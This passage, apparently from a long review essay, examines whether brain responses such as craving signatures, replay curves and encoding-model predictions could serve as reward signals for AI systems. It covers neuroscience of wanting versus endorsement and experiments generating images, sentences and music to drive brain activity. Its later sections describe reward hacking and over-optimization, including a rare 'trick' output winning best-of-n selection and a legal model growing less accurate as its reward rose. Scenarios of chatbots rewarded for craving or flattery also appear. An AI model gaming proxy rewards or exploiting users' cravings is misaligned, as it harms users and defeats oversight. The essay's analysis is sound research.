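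A developer who looked only at the 0.47 figure might have used the regression as a reward model for generated videos. The regression would have predicted much the same curve for every video, so it would have given almost no information about which video, or which version of a scene, was better.

### Does averaging remove the useful signal?

Sahu and Pandey argue that TRIBE v2 fails here because it learned to predict a typical response. In their view, averaging across people pulls unusual responses towards the mean, which removes the variation between people and between moments that behaviour depends on.

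They looked for the lost information by repeating the regression on the features that TRIBE v2 receives from its three pretrained networks. With the visual features, predictions correlated at 0.12 with a video's own replay curve and 0.05 with other videos' curves, a borderline difference (*p* = 0.06). With a second set of visual features, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.00 (*p* = 0.004). The sound features, text features and predicted cortical responses showed no such difference. This suggests that a weak signal in the visual features is lost when the model converts them into predicted brain activity, but the researchers call the evidence suggestive at best.

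Rodrigues (2026), in *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, made a similar comparison for another behaviour, whether people later recognize a short clip. He used 499 three-second clips from Memento10k and 820 longer clips from VideoMem. He fitted one regression to predict memorability from TRIBE v2's predicted brain activity and another to predict it from the features of TRIBE v2's visual network. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and actual memorability.

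| Training clips | Test clips | Predicted cortex | Visual features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memento10k | Other Memento10k clips | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| VideoMem | Other VideoMem clips | 0.415 | 0.368 |
| Memento10k | VideoMem | 0.377 | 0.301 |
| VideoMem | Memento10k | 0.139 | 0.450 |

Rodrigues had planned to test whether predicted cortical activity would perform better on Memento10k, but it performed worse. It performed better on VideoMem, and although that result was unplanned, it recurred each of the ten times he divided the clips differently. Simplifying the visual features did not reproduce the advantage, so converting them to predicted brain activity does more than compress them. However, this control does not fully isolate the contribution of the brain data, because TRIBE v2 can also use any sound and speech in a clip.

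His results show that averaging does not remove everything relevant to behaviour. TRIBE v2 computes its predictions from the video alone, so they cannot contain information that the video lacks. In the notation used for EEG, I(*P*; *B* | *X*) is zero when *B* is a predicted response. But the predictions may put some of the video's information in a form that a simple regression can learn from a few hundred examples. Nobody could have known in advance which data set would benefit, which is a difficulty for developers. Other systems that use images and language already reach 0.67 to 0.74 on memorability.

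Rodrigues's method is also a better example for marketing tools to follow than relabeling a brain region. He fitted the predicted responses to measurements of people's memory and tested the fit on new clips, which gives a "memorability" score a known error rate. He also found that tracking how the predicted response changed during a clip didn't predict memorability any better than using its average alone, because memorability affects the brain within the first second and the model makes only one prediction per second. A Hook Score based on the first three seconds has the same coarse timing.

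Another weakness of the averaging explanation is that a replay curve is a total over many viewers, so individual differences should largely cancel out of it too. In the neuroforecasting experiments, the brain responses most useful for predicting a crowd's behavior were those that people shared. Averaging across people would be a much stronger explanation for a failure to predict what one viewer replays.

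The released model has no settings for individuals, so Sahu and Pandey also fitted separate encoding models to four people's scans to try to capture the differences between them. They then calculated how similar the four predicted responses were in each second. This imitates inter-subject correlation, which Dmochowski and colleagues had measured with EEG and found to track audience behaviour. The predicted similarity did not track replay (*r* = −0.04, *p* = 0.34).

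Agreement between predicted brain responses is a weak substitute for agreement between measured ones. Viewers can lose interest, but encoding models always process the whole video, so agreement between their predictions depends only on how similar the models are. The predictions were also inaccurate, correlating with measured responses at about 0.15 for new episodes of *Friends* and 0.10 for films.

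### Popular videos and the reasons people replay them

The study used only videos with a YouTube replay graph, so all 48 were popular. This matters most for a second test, in which Sahu and Pandey compared each video's average predicted activity with its views and likes. The rank correlations were −0.09 for views and −0.14 for likes, neither of them significant. View counts varied widely, from 80,000 to 9 billion, but the sample contained no real failures. Views also depend on a channel's follower count and how long a video has been online, which could hide a small effect of the content.

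Using only the first minute limits the comparison of moments and leaves out later scenes, even ones that viewers often replay. In a ten-minute video, the first minute contains 10 of the graph's 100 positions, and 29% of the videos had fewer than 10 in their first minute. The first minute also includes the opening, where the general habit of replaying beginnings is strongest.

The test also leaves out the ventral striatum, the region with the most support in the neuroforecasting experiments. Sahu and Pandey suggest repeating the test with an encoding model trained on scans that include the nucleus accumbens. A positive result would support the idea behind the Hook Score, but researchers would still have to show that current tools predict activity in that region accurately.

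Even a perfect prediction of what people replay would not show what they enjoyed or approved of. Someone may replay a joke because it was funny, a car crash because it was shocking, or a step in a recipe because they couldn't hear the cook. If a developer rewarded a system for making instructional videos that people replay, the system could learn to explain important steps unclearly.

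## Craving, self-control and the gap between a brain response and endorsement

People sometimes want things they wish they did not want. A smoker who is trying to quit may crave a cigarette, and a brain scan that correctly detected the craving would still indicate that they want the cigarette. Craving is therefore a good test of whether an accurate brain signal is also a good guide to what a person endorses.

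### A brain pattern that predicts craving

Koban, Wager and Kober (2023), in *A neuromarker for drug and food craving distinguishes drug users from non-users*, scanned 99 people with fMRI as they looked at pictures of drugs and food and rated how much they craved them. Some participants regularly used cigarettes, alcohol or cocaine. The researchers fitted a decoding model to the scans and named the result the Neurobiological Craving Signature (NCS). It gives each voxel a weight, which is positive where activity accompanies stronger craving. The score of a new scan is a weighted sum:

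NCS score = Σ *w*_v × *a*_v

where *a*_v is the activity in voxel *v* and *w*_v is its weight. The pattern includes parts of both main valuation regions, the ventral striatum and the vmPFC. It predicted the craving ratings of people whose scans the researchers had left out of the fitting. The difference between a person's responses to drug pictures and food pictures also separated drug users from non-users with 82% accuracy.

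*The neurobiological cravings signature (NCS) as a predictive neuromarker of clinical outcomes* (Löfberg, Harp and colleagues, 2026) applied the pattern to scans of 39 patients in treatment for alcohol use disorder, who saw pictures of alcoholic and non-alcoholic drinks. The scores accounted for 29% of the variance in the craving that patients reported on the day of the scan. During the 12 weeks after treatment, 19 of the 20 patients with higher scores relapsed into heavy drinking, compared with 11 of the 19 with lower scores.

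The pattern was less useful for predicting who would relapse. At the best cut-off, it correctly identified 20 of the 30 patients who relapsed and 7 of the 9 who did not, or 27 of the 39 overall. Predicting relapse for everyone would have been correct for 30. Löfberg and colleagues also chose the cut-off using the same patients, so it would probably be less accurate for new ones.

Other results are mixed. In *Ketogenic diet reduces a neurobiological craving signature in inpatients*, the NCS did not correlate with alcohol patients' own ratings of craving or wanting. *Brain Functional Connectivity Signatures of Craving Across Substance Use Disorders* (2026) presents a different pattern, based on how activity in separate regions rises and falls together. This pattern predicted craving in two outside groups, one of 41 alcohol-dependent patients and one of 28 smokers, and tracked changes in the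 smokers' craving between sated and craving states. Researchers can evidently detect craving to some extent, and better models may detect it well.

### What a system rewarded for craving would learn

Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot for raising the NCS and can predict the NCS perfectly. A smoker asks how to get through the evening without a cigarette. One answer suggests a walk and nicotine gum, and reminds her why she is quitting. Another answer, which describes the first cigarette after dinner in vivid detail, gets the higher reward.

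The chatbot would also learn to avoid mentioning harm. When Koban and colleagues asked participants to think about the long-term consequences of some of the drugs and foods, both the NCS and reported craving fell. Drug users and non-users respond differently, so a system that tried many kinds of content on each person could also find out who was addicted, and to what, and show them more content about it.

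A developer could make a similar mistake without choosing craving as the target. *Association of Neural Responses to Drug Cues With Subsequent Relapse* compared people in treatment for stimulant use with a control group. The patients' nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to drug pictures than the controls' did, and less strongly to food. The accumbens has the best record of any region in neuroforecasting. A system rewarded for raising accumbens activity would get more reward from showing drug images to a user who was addicted than to one who wasn't.

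A treatment app could instead use the NCS as a penalty and learn to reduce craving. Most people who have sought treatment would probably approve. But neither a penalty nor a reward would suit everyone, because the NCS measures craving for food as well as drugs, and a patient who has lost her appetite during chemotherapy may want to crave food again.

### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent decades showing that people may not always enjoy what they crave. This makes craving a less reliable guide to value. Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the pull of a reward or a reminder of it, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. The two usually occur together, but they depend on partly different brain systems.

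Rats can't report pleasure, so researchers film their faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Berridge, Venier and Robinson (1989) destroyed almost all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, yet they still licked their lips when sugar reached their mouths. Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003) found that mutant mice with extra dopamine pursued a sweet reward more eagerly without seeming to like it more. Liking depends more on small areas that respond to the brain's own opioids, including one of about a cubic millimetre in the rat's nucleus accumbens.

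In another experiment, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that a squirt of disgustingly salty water followed whenever a metal lever appeared, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, although they had never enjoyed the salty water. Only the rats' bodily state had changed, so an encoding model that predicts brain responses from the stimulus alone would have missed the difference.

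The human evidence is less direct. In a small preliminary experiment, Leyton, Casey and colleagues (2005) gave cocaine users a drink that temporarily lowers dopamine production. The drink reduced their craving for cocaine but not the euphoria they felt from taking it. Some people with Parkinson's disease start to gamble or shop compulsively when they take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors, and often stop when the dose is lowered. However, Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) found that a drug that raises dopamine increased people's pleasure in music, and one that blocks dopamine reduced it. Craving and enjoyment may therefore be less cleanly separated for human pleasures than for sugar in rats.

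fMRI makes the two hard to tell apart, because it does not show which chemical the nerve cells are using. Higher activity in the accumbens might mean that a person is enjoying a video or only that she wants to see the next one. If wanting is easier to increase, training could produce a video feed that people keep checking and do not enjoy.

### Desires that people do not want to act on

Even a reliable measure of liking would not be enough, because a smoker who enjoys every cigarette may still want to quit. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the standard philosophical account of this conflict. It distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. The important kind of second-order desire for Frankfurt is a second-order volition, which means wanting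 a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

His example of the difference is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug so that he can understand them better. The doctor does not want the craving to lead him to take the drug. He might be pleased by a high NCS score, but he would still be horrified by a system that used it to decide what to give him.

Frankfurt also describes three addicts. An unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. A willing addict is content to be moved by his craving. A "wanton" addict has no view about which of his desires he should act on. All three could have the same NCS score, and a system rewarded for raising it would push all three towards the drug, although only the willing addict wants that.

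Gary Watson (1975) objected in *Free Agency* that second-order desires are only more desires. If a desire to smoke does not by itself show what a person endorses, it is unclear why a desire about that desire should, and adding a third level raises the same question. He proposed that endorsement depends on what a person judges to be good. Watson's account and the second-order account disagree about what shows endorsement, but both imply that a desire's strength is not enough.

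Endorsement can also change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The third layer includes preferences about which motives should govern action. Kanwal and Tran stress that all four layers change as people use technology. A chatbot could therefore close the gap between craving and endorsement in the wrong way, by gradually persuading an unwilling smoker that she is happy to smoke. Kanwal and Tran want developers to judge AI systems partly by how the systems change people's preferences over time and whether people endorse those changes on reflection.

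### Dieters whose value signals included health

Reflection also happens in the brain, so some brain signals might include a person's considered aims. This is the best reply to the argument from craving. The main evidence for it comes from *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, in which Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009) scanned the brains of 37 people who said they were dieting. Participants rated 50 foods separately for taste and health. They then chose between each food and a reference food they had rated as neutral, knowing that one of their choices would be selected at random and they would have to eat the food they had picked.

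The researchers divided participants by what they chose. The 19 self-controllers turned down most foods they liked but considered unhealthy, while the other 18 chose by taste alone. In both groups, activity in the vmPFC rose with how strongly a person wanted the food at the moment of choice. This activity reflected both taste and health in the self-controllers, but only taste in the others.

Suppose a person rates cake 2 for taste and −2 for health, and an apple 1 for taste and 2 for health. If her value signal adds the two ratings, cake scores 0 and the apple scores 3. If the signal reflects only the taste rating, cake scores 2 and the apple scores 1. A system that chose snacks by the first signal would offer the apple, which is presumably what a dieter would want.

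The participants who gave in were also dieting, but their vmPFC activity did not reflect the aim that had led them to diet. A system that followed this activity would have offered them food they were trying to avoid. The signal matched considered aims only in participants who already acted on them, so it failed in those who most needed help.

How Hare and colleagues measured the signal also contributed to the result. For each person, they used the voxels where activity most closely followed the strength of that person's choices. If health guides someone's choices, these voxels will tend to follow health too. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the vmPFC reveals an aim that a person's choices do not.

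*Can we have a second helping?* (Scholz, Chan et al., 2022) repeated the experiment in a preregistered study of 80 people in the Netherlands. Only six met the original definition of a self-controller, so the researchers relaxed it, which gave groups of 15 and 65. Activity in the vmPFC again rose with the strength of people's choices, and again reflected health only in the self-controllers. But the difference between the groups was not significant (*p* = 0.093), and the original study had not reported a direct test of it. The effect of health in the self-controllers was also no longer significant when the researchers averaged activity over the whole vmPFC instead of picking each person's best voxel.

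A developer might look for a separate signal of self-control. Hare and colleagues proposed that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), on the outer side of the frontal lobe, adjusts the value signal to include health. They found more activity there when people resisted temptation than when they gave in. Scholz and colleagues replicated this result when they used each person's best voxel in the dlPFC. But the same procedure also produced a "self-control" effect in white matter, which consists mostly of the fibres that connect brain regions and should not show one. The dlPFC effect disappeared when they averaged over the whole region.

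### How the question changes the signal

In *Focusing Attention on the Health Aspects of Foods Changes Value Signals*, Hare, Malmaud and Rangel (2011) tested whether an instruction could make non-dieters respond more like the self-controllers. The 33 participants made choices about 180 foods in blocks of ten. Before each block, they were told to consider the food's healthiness, its taste, or whatever came to mind, and always to choose what they preferred. After the health instruction, they made healthier choices, and their vmPFC activity responded more to how healthy they considered the food.

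This is encouraging because it suggests that a brief reminder can make the signal reflect a considered aim. But it also means that a person's value signal for the same food depends on what someone has just asked her to think about, and the recordings can't show which signal reflects her real preference. A restaurant could ask about taste and an insurer about health, and each could truthfully say it was relying on her brain response.

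The problem would be worse for a chatbot's answers, where people disagree about which question to ask. Asking "How does this feel to read?" might favour flattery, while asking "Would you want a friend to tell you this?" might favour honesty. In Donoso's proposal, people simply read the answers, which is closest to the instruction to consider whatever comes to mind.

Less obvious cues can change the signal too. *From attributes to value* (2025) tested colour-coded frames around foods. When people stated how much they would pay, a red frame raised vmPFC activity compared with its control condition, but green and yellow frames did not. False beliefs can also change the signal, because a health rating records only what a person thinks is healthy. An AI system could raise a self-controller's value signal for a sugary cereal bar by calling it "natural", without changing the bar.

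A considered aim may also disappear from the signal later. *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* links dlPFC activity during efforts to diet to changes in preference that fade when the effort ends. *The Presence of Real Food Usurps Hypothetical Health Value Judgment* compared people's brain signals in the scanner with what they ate at a buffet. Health contributed about equally to vmPFC activity in lean and overweight people, and in both groups those with a stronger health signal ate a greater share of healthy food. Yet the overweight group ate a greater share of unhealthy food overall than the lean group. A signal recorded while people look at pictures of food may include aims that influence them less when the food is real.

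### Butlin on human reward functions

If value signals vary so much with circumstances, a developer might look for something more basic underneath them. The philosopher Patrick Butlin considers this option in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021). He starts from the idea that an AI system should learn what individual people value and then promote it. People value things in many ways, including through choices, conscious desires and the values the brain assigns to actions without our awareness, so an AI system needs to know which of these to learn.

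He proposes that a set of a person's values is a good target only if a life that scored highly on those values would be good for that person. One candidate is her reward function, which he defines as her innate disposition to treat stimuli as having value for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact have positive value in a normal human reward function, and injury and illness have negative value. Ice cream, books and particular friends are not part of it, because people must learn to value them.

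The argument for targeting a person's innate reward function is that she learns her other values from it, and what she learns depends on the circumstances of her life. Two women with the same innate rewards may learn to love different things if one grows up near a casino and the other near a lake. A life rich in innate reward would have plenty of food, little physical suffering and, if social reward requires real relationships, good friends and family.

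Butlin cites psychological evidence that people are motivated to explore, play and learn for their own sake, and the theory that making progress in learning is itself rewarding. If that is right, a high-reward life would also include knowledge and growing abilities, which it might otherwise seem to lack.

He then gives three reasons for doubt:

- **The source of reward.** In standard reinforcement learning, a learner receives reward from its environment. In people, the brain produces the reward signal itself. If we think of the learner as a part of the brain that receives this signal, direct brain stimulation could provide a "high-reward" life to someone lying in bed.
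- **Pleasure.** Nobody is sure how pleasure relates to reward. If they are the same, a life of simulated pleasures would score very highly. Many philosophers think that such a life would not be good, however pleasant it felt.
- **Whether people have reward functions at all.** The brain seems to have several systems for learning values, and each may use a different reward function. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of how people learn and choose.

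Berridge's work adds to the second doubt because it suggests that even "reward" in the everyday sense has at least two parts. Another way to avoid simulated lives would be to define reward as achieving what a person wants for its own sake, such as her children's flourishing. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx objects that this leads to a regress, because people seem to acquire new goals by learning, and learning already needs something to aim for.

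Byrnes gives a further reason not to treat reward as a person's aim. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he compares the brain's learning system to an agent with desires and a "little demon" that manipulates them. Suppose someone offers a woman a drug that would make gambling intensely rewarding. She can foresee the high reward and still refuse because she does not want to become a gambler.

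Activity in the brain's valuation regions largely reflects learned values, such as a dieter's concern for health, so RLHB would not measure innate reward.

### Fairness, promises and unwelcome truths

Some values concern more than the experience of the person whose brain produces the signal. Suppose three colleagues ask a chatbot to divide a bonus while a fourth is on leave. A proposal that gives the fourth very little may please all three readers, and averaging their brain responses would only show that it pleased them. Valuation regions do respond to other people's interests. Hare, Camerer and colleagues (2010) found that vmPFC activity tracked how much people valued giving to different charities. But such activity measures how much the reader cares about others, and the absent colleague has a claim to a fair share even if none of the three cares about her.

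A promise can conflict with what a person wants in the moment. A man has promised to help his sister move house on Saturday, and a friend then offers him a concert ticket for the same day. The concert may produce a much larger response in his brain's valuation regions than the move. But his sister asked for a promise so that she could rely on him even if something more attractive came up, and he may be glad on Sunday that he kept it.

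Unpleasant truths create a more direct problem for Donoso's proposal to penalize outputs that cause negative affect. If a patient asks whether her test result is serious, an honest answer may frighten her and a vague one may comfort her. The penalty would favour the vague answer, even though she will probably endorse having heard the honest one if it leads her to start treatment in time.

### Ratings and clicks as evidence of endorsement

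Developers already train AI systems on signals with many of the same failings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that the preference-based approach dominates alignment theory and practice, although its proponents recognize serious difficulties. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes human feedback as an indirect measure of the reward developers want.

Training a model on user ratings can make it flatter people. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that had been holding this tendency in check. Clicks can also conflict with people's stated preferences. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking showed users more angry and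 hostile political posts, but users did not prefer the political posts it selected.

| Evidence | What can raise it without endorsement | Can the person reconsider first? |
|---|---|---|
| Click | A misleading headline, habit, craving | Yes, but people often click quickly |
| Rating | Flattery, a confident mistake | Yes |
| Brain response | Craving, surprise, an advertiser's cue | Usually not |
| Answer to a question a month later | Poor memory, the wish to justify a choice | Yes |

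None of these measures includes the absent colleague unless someone asks about her, so it would be unfair to reject brain signals only because they are imperfect. But ratings have one clear advantage: a person can use them to disown her first reaction. The smoker can crave the after-dinner cigarette and still rate the description of it as a terrible answer. She can also explain her rating and correct it if she changes her mind.

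To compare brain responses fairly with clicks and ratings, researchers could test how well each predicts later endorsement. They could record all three while people read a chatbot's advice, then ask the same people a month later whether they were glad to have received it. If adding brain responses improved predictions for new people and new advice, brain responses would contain evidence of endorsement that clicks and ratings do not.

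The later answer would need checking too. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was initially weak. Someone who followed bad advice may therefore say she is glad she did. Researchers could reduce this problem by also asking people beforehand what kind of advice they would want to follow, and by giving most weight to cases where the earlier and later answers agree.

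## Images, sentences and music designed to produce chosen brain responses

Researchers can also use an encoding model, which predicts the brain's response to an image, to search for an image that should produce a response they have chosen. In several experiments, content found this way changed brain activity in people whose scans were not used to build the model. Training an AI system to raise a predicted brain response is the same kind of search, so these experiments indicate what such training might produce.

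### The search loop

Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026), in *NEvo*, searched for short videos that should strongly activate a chosen part of the visual cortex. Their method works like animal breeding:

1. Software writes 20 descriptions by picking options from lists of subjects, moods, lighting, camera movements and so on.
2. An AI generator turns each description into a picture or a two-second video.
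3. An encoding model predicts the response of every voxel in the target region, and the average is the candidate's score.
4. The software keeps the best 30%, mixes their options to make new descriptions, changes some options at random, and returns to step 2.

Each search tried about 400 still pictures, then animated the best one in about 200 ways. The winning videos for a face-selective region contained faces, and those for a motion-selective region contained strong, coherent movement. In one test, every video had to begin with two stacked discs of plasticine. When the target was a region involved in social perception, the search gave the discs face-like features and made them interact.

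The last step is to show the selected content to people and record their brain activity. Tang and colleagues leave this to future work, so their results apply only to the encoding model.

A faster method is to calculate how a small change to each part of an image would alter the prediction, make the changes that raise it, and repeat. Bladon and Bent (2026) did this for 3,000 steps per image in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. The images for the face area contained eyes, noses and mouths. The images for an area that responds to places contained only parallel lines, which the researchers did not think looked like scenes.

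The best artificial face image had a predicted response of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a face. The ratio of these figures means little because zero on this scale represents average activity rather than no activity. Bladon and Bent describe such images as "adversarial super-stimuli", but they did not scan anyone, so it is unknown whether a real face area would respond more strongly to the artificial image than to the photograph.

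### From monkey neurons to human language

MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* describes the best-known early test in a living brain. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) matched units in an image-recognition network to neurons in monkeys' V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex. They then generated images to push chosen neurons beyond their usual range of activity. The neurons were about 40% more active for these images than for natural ones. For most of the neurons tested, they could also raise one neuron's activity with little increase in its neighbours' activity.

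The search found synthetic images that produced the intended brain responses, but the model was only about 54% accurate at predicting responses to these images, compared with nearly 90% for natural ones.

*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to sentences. The language network is a set of regions, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond to language. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner, and the researchers fitted a ridge regression to predict the network's average response from the activations of the language model GPT2-XL. On held-out sentences, the predictions correlated with the recordings at 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.

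The researchers then scored about 1.8 million existing sentences and selected the 250 with the highest predicted responses ("drive" sentences) and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences). Three new people read them mixed in with the original 1,000. The response was 85.7% higher for the drive sentences than for the original sentences, and 97.5% lower for the suppress sentences. When four other people read the sentences in separate blocks for each kind, the differences were in the same direction but smaller, at 12.9% and 56.6%.

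Sentences that produced strong responses were not necessarily well written. One sentence meant to drive the network was "Buy sell signals remains a particular," while one meant to suppress it was "We were sitting on the couch." The network responded most to sentences that were moderately grammatical and plausible, perhaps because they were enough like language to process but took effort to understand. Responses were lower for sentences that were easy to picture (*r* = −0.30) and slightly lower for positive ones (*r* = −0.15). A writing assistant rewarded for activity in this network could learn to write awkwardly, even if the model predicted readers' brain responses accurately.

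In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) generated images for five visual regions using average predictions for four people, then showed the images to four other people during brain scans. Three of the regions responded significantly more to images designed for them than to images designed for other regions. This shows that the images were selective, but not that they were more effective than good photographs.

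### Images for the amygdala

Visual and language regions respond fairly directly to what a person sees or reads. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) also targeted the amygdala, a deep structure involved in emotion. Their software converts an ordinary picture to a list of numbers and adjusts them to raise or lower the predicted response. An image generator then turns the numbers back into a picture.

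For the amygdala experiment, the researchers averaged encoding models fitted to eight people. They scanned six new people viewing five sets of 65 images, and each image was shown twice.

| Image set | How the researchers chose it | Amygdala response compared with neutral photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral photographs | Predicted response closest to zero | – |
| High photographs | Highest predictions among 72,000 photographs | Higher (*p* < 0.001) |
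| Low photographs | Lowest predictions among the same photographs | Lower (*p* = 0.002) |
| Generated high | Neutral photographs altered to raise the prediction | Higher (*p* < 0.001) |
| Generated low | Neutral photographs altered to lower the prediction | Lower, but not significantly (*p* = 0.088) |

The software could therefore turn a neutral picture into one that raised amygdala activity in people it had no data on. But the generated images did no better than the best photographs (*p* = 0.87), so a developer could have searched a photo library instead. The tests also averaged over the six viewers and treated the images as the sample, so they are better evidence that similar images would affect these six people than that the same images would affect people in general.

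Most of the images generated to produce a high amygdala response showed faces with strong expressions, including smiles, open mouths and visible teeth. Those generated to produce a low response mainly showed buildings and vehicles. The amygdala response would not show whether someone liked a street scene more than a smiling stranger.

The generated high images also produced more activity than the high photographs in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, one of the regions where Donoso would look for value. Chen and colleagues suggest that this was because people worked harder to recognize somewhat unnatural pictures. If so, a system rewarded for activity in that region could raise its score by making pictures look less natural.

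The personalized part of NeuroVolve is less well tested because the researchers did not show the personalized images to the people they were made for. They used each of the eight people's own encoding model to generate 1,000 images per region, and kept the 50 with the highest predicted responses. In all six visual regions studied, images made for the same person resembled each other more than images made for different people. For the face area, pairs of people whose best photographs were alike also tended to have similar generated images (*r* = 0.80). The researchers cite their own earlier experiment, in which individually tailored images produced stronger responses in some higher visual regions.

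### Live EEG and a trained music generator

Measuring a person's brain responses live can remove the need for an encoding model. In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) had ten people memorize a target image and then look at a series of generated ones. Software compared features of the EEG for each image with those for the target, and used the similarity to choose what to generate next. Over ten rounds, people rated the images as increasingly similar to the target. These ratings also correlated with the EEG similarity scores. However, the researchers excluded four of the ten people from the correlation analysis because of poor recordings, and they do not report a numerical threshold for exclusion.

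Li and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their abstract also lists emotion regulation among the human tests. In that task, average ratings of how happy the images made people feel rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the feedback came from these ratings rather than from EEG, so the result shows that software can find images that make people happier by asking them how they feel.

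The rest of the MindPilot experiments used simulated EEG. The best simulator's predictions correlated with real EEG at 0.34, close to the estimated lower noise ceiling of 0.39. In one simulated search, the average similarity to the target rose from 0.60 for random images to 0.85 at the best step. Nobody viewed those images, and choosing the best step by its score exaggerates the improvement.

Neupane, Maharjan and colleagues, in *Brainwave Entrainment via Generative Audio Models*, went further and used a brain-based reward to train a generator. They wanted music that increases alpha waves, EEG rhythms of 8–13 hertz that are common in relaxed wakefulness. They recorded 49 people with a single-channel headband, using 43 pieces of music, and calculated

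*r* = (alpha during music − alpha at rest) / alpha at rest

A reward model learned to predict which of two clips had the higher *r*. The researchers then trained MusicGen, an AI music generator, to raise the predicted score, which climbed from −3 to about 9.

When people listened to the generators' output, alpha fell below its resting level for both the trained and the untrained generator. It fell somewhat less for the trained one, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.381). The validation sample was small, so the test may have missed a modest effect of training. Still, the large rise in the score did not predict how listeners' brains responded.

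The reward model was weak, with a final validation error of 0.56, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Every seven-second clip had the score of a whole listening session, so there were only 43 distinct scores to learn from. The published training objective also has no penalty for drifting from the original generator, unlike the objective in Donoso's proposal.

### Choosing the best of 100 candidates

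The simplest way to optimize a score is to generate many candidates and keep the highest-scoring one. Suppose that across candidates the score and the endorsed value have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and measure both in standard deviations from their means. A candidate with score *z* then has an expected endorsed value of ρ*z*. The highest of 100 random scores is about 2.5 on average, so

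expected endorsed value of the winner ≈ 2.5ρ

The table gives the result for three correlations and three numbers of candidates. The correlations between brain responses and endorsed value are illustrative, not measured.

| Correlation ρ | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| −0.2 | −0.31 | −0.5 | −0.77 |

At a correlation of 0.4, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 candidates helps considerably, although the winner is still worse than an average candidate about one time in seven. At 0.06, the winner is worse than average 44% of the time, so the 99 extra candidates add almost no benefit. The correlation can also be negative, for instance if the score tracks craving in people who are trying to quit, and then searching through more candidates does more harm.

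With a positive correlation, the expected value in this example keeps rising as the number of candidates grows. Over-optimization, in which the score rises while true quality falls, happens only if the relation between the two changes among the highest scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example of this.

 The generator in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* has three possible outputs:

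| Output | How often it appears | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Trick | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

For ordinary outputs, the score has a correlation of 0.88 with true quality. But the trick has the highest score, so it is chosen whenever it appears among the candidates. A single random output has an expected quality of 0.74. Choosing the best-scoring of four raises this to 0.84, because the good output usually scores higher than the mediocre one and the trick is still rare. With 100 candidates, the trick appears 87% of the time, and expected quality falls to 0.47, much lower than for a single random output.

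The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. The normal example shows that it does not happen with every score. A developer who has tested a score only on ordinary outputs cannot tell whether it will happen with that score, because the trick is too rare among those outputs to affect the test much.

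### Leaving the training data

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in reward models in 2023. Collecting real human judgments at every step would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained AI systems on an imperfect copy of it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes their finding that, as the trained system moved away from the original, the gold reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, then declined.

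Training data constrain a model's predictions only for material similar to the data. Many models that fit those data equally well would disagree about other material. A search for the highest score tends to find material that the model scores too highly, and such errors are more common where the model had no similar training data.

Besides searching existing text, Tuckute and colleagues altered random sentences step by step to raise or lower the response that an encoding model predicted in the language network. In two people, the sentences altered to raise the response increased it by 57%, but those altered to lower it did not reduce it. Many of the altered sentences resembled word lists, which the model had never been trained on.

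*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which the decline began early, using a language model trained with an imperfect reward to answer legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the model's answers to 141 of 320 test questions had changed from right to wrong, and only 4 from wrong to right. Its answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

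### Fooling the predictor and changing the brain

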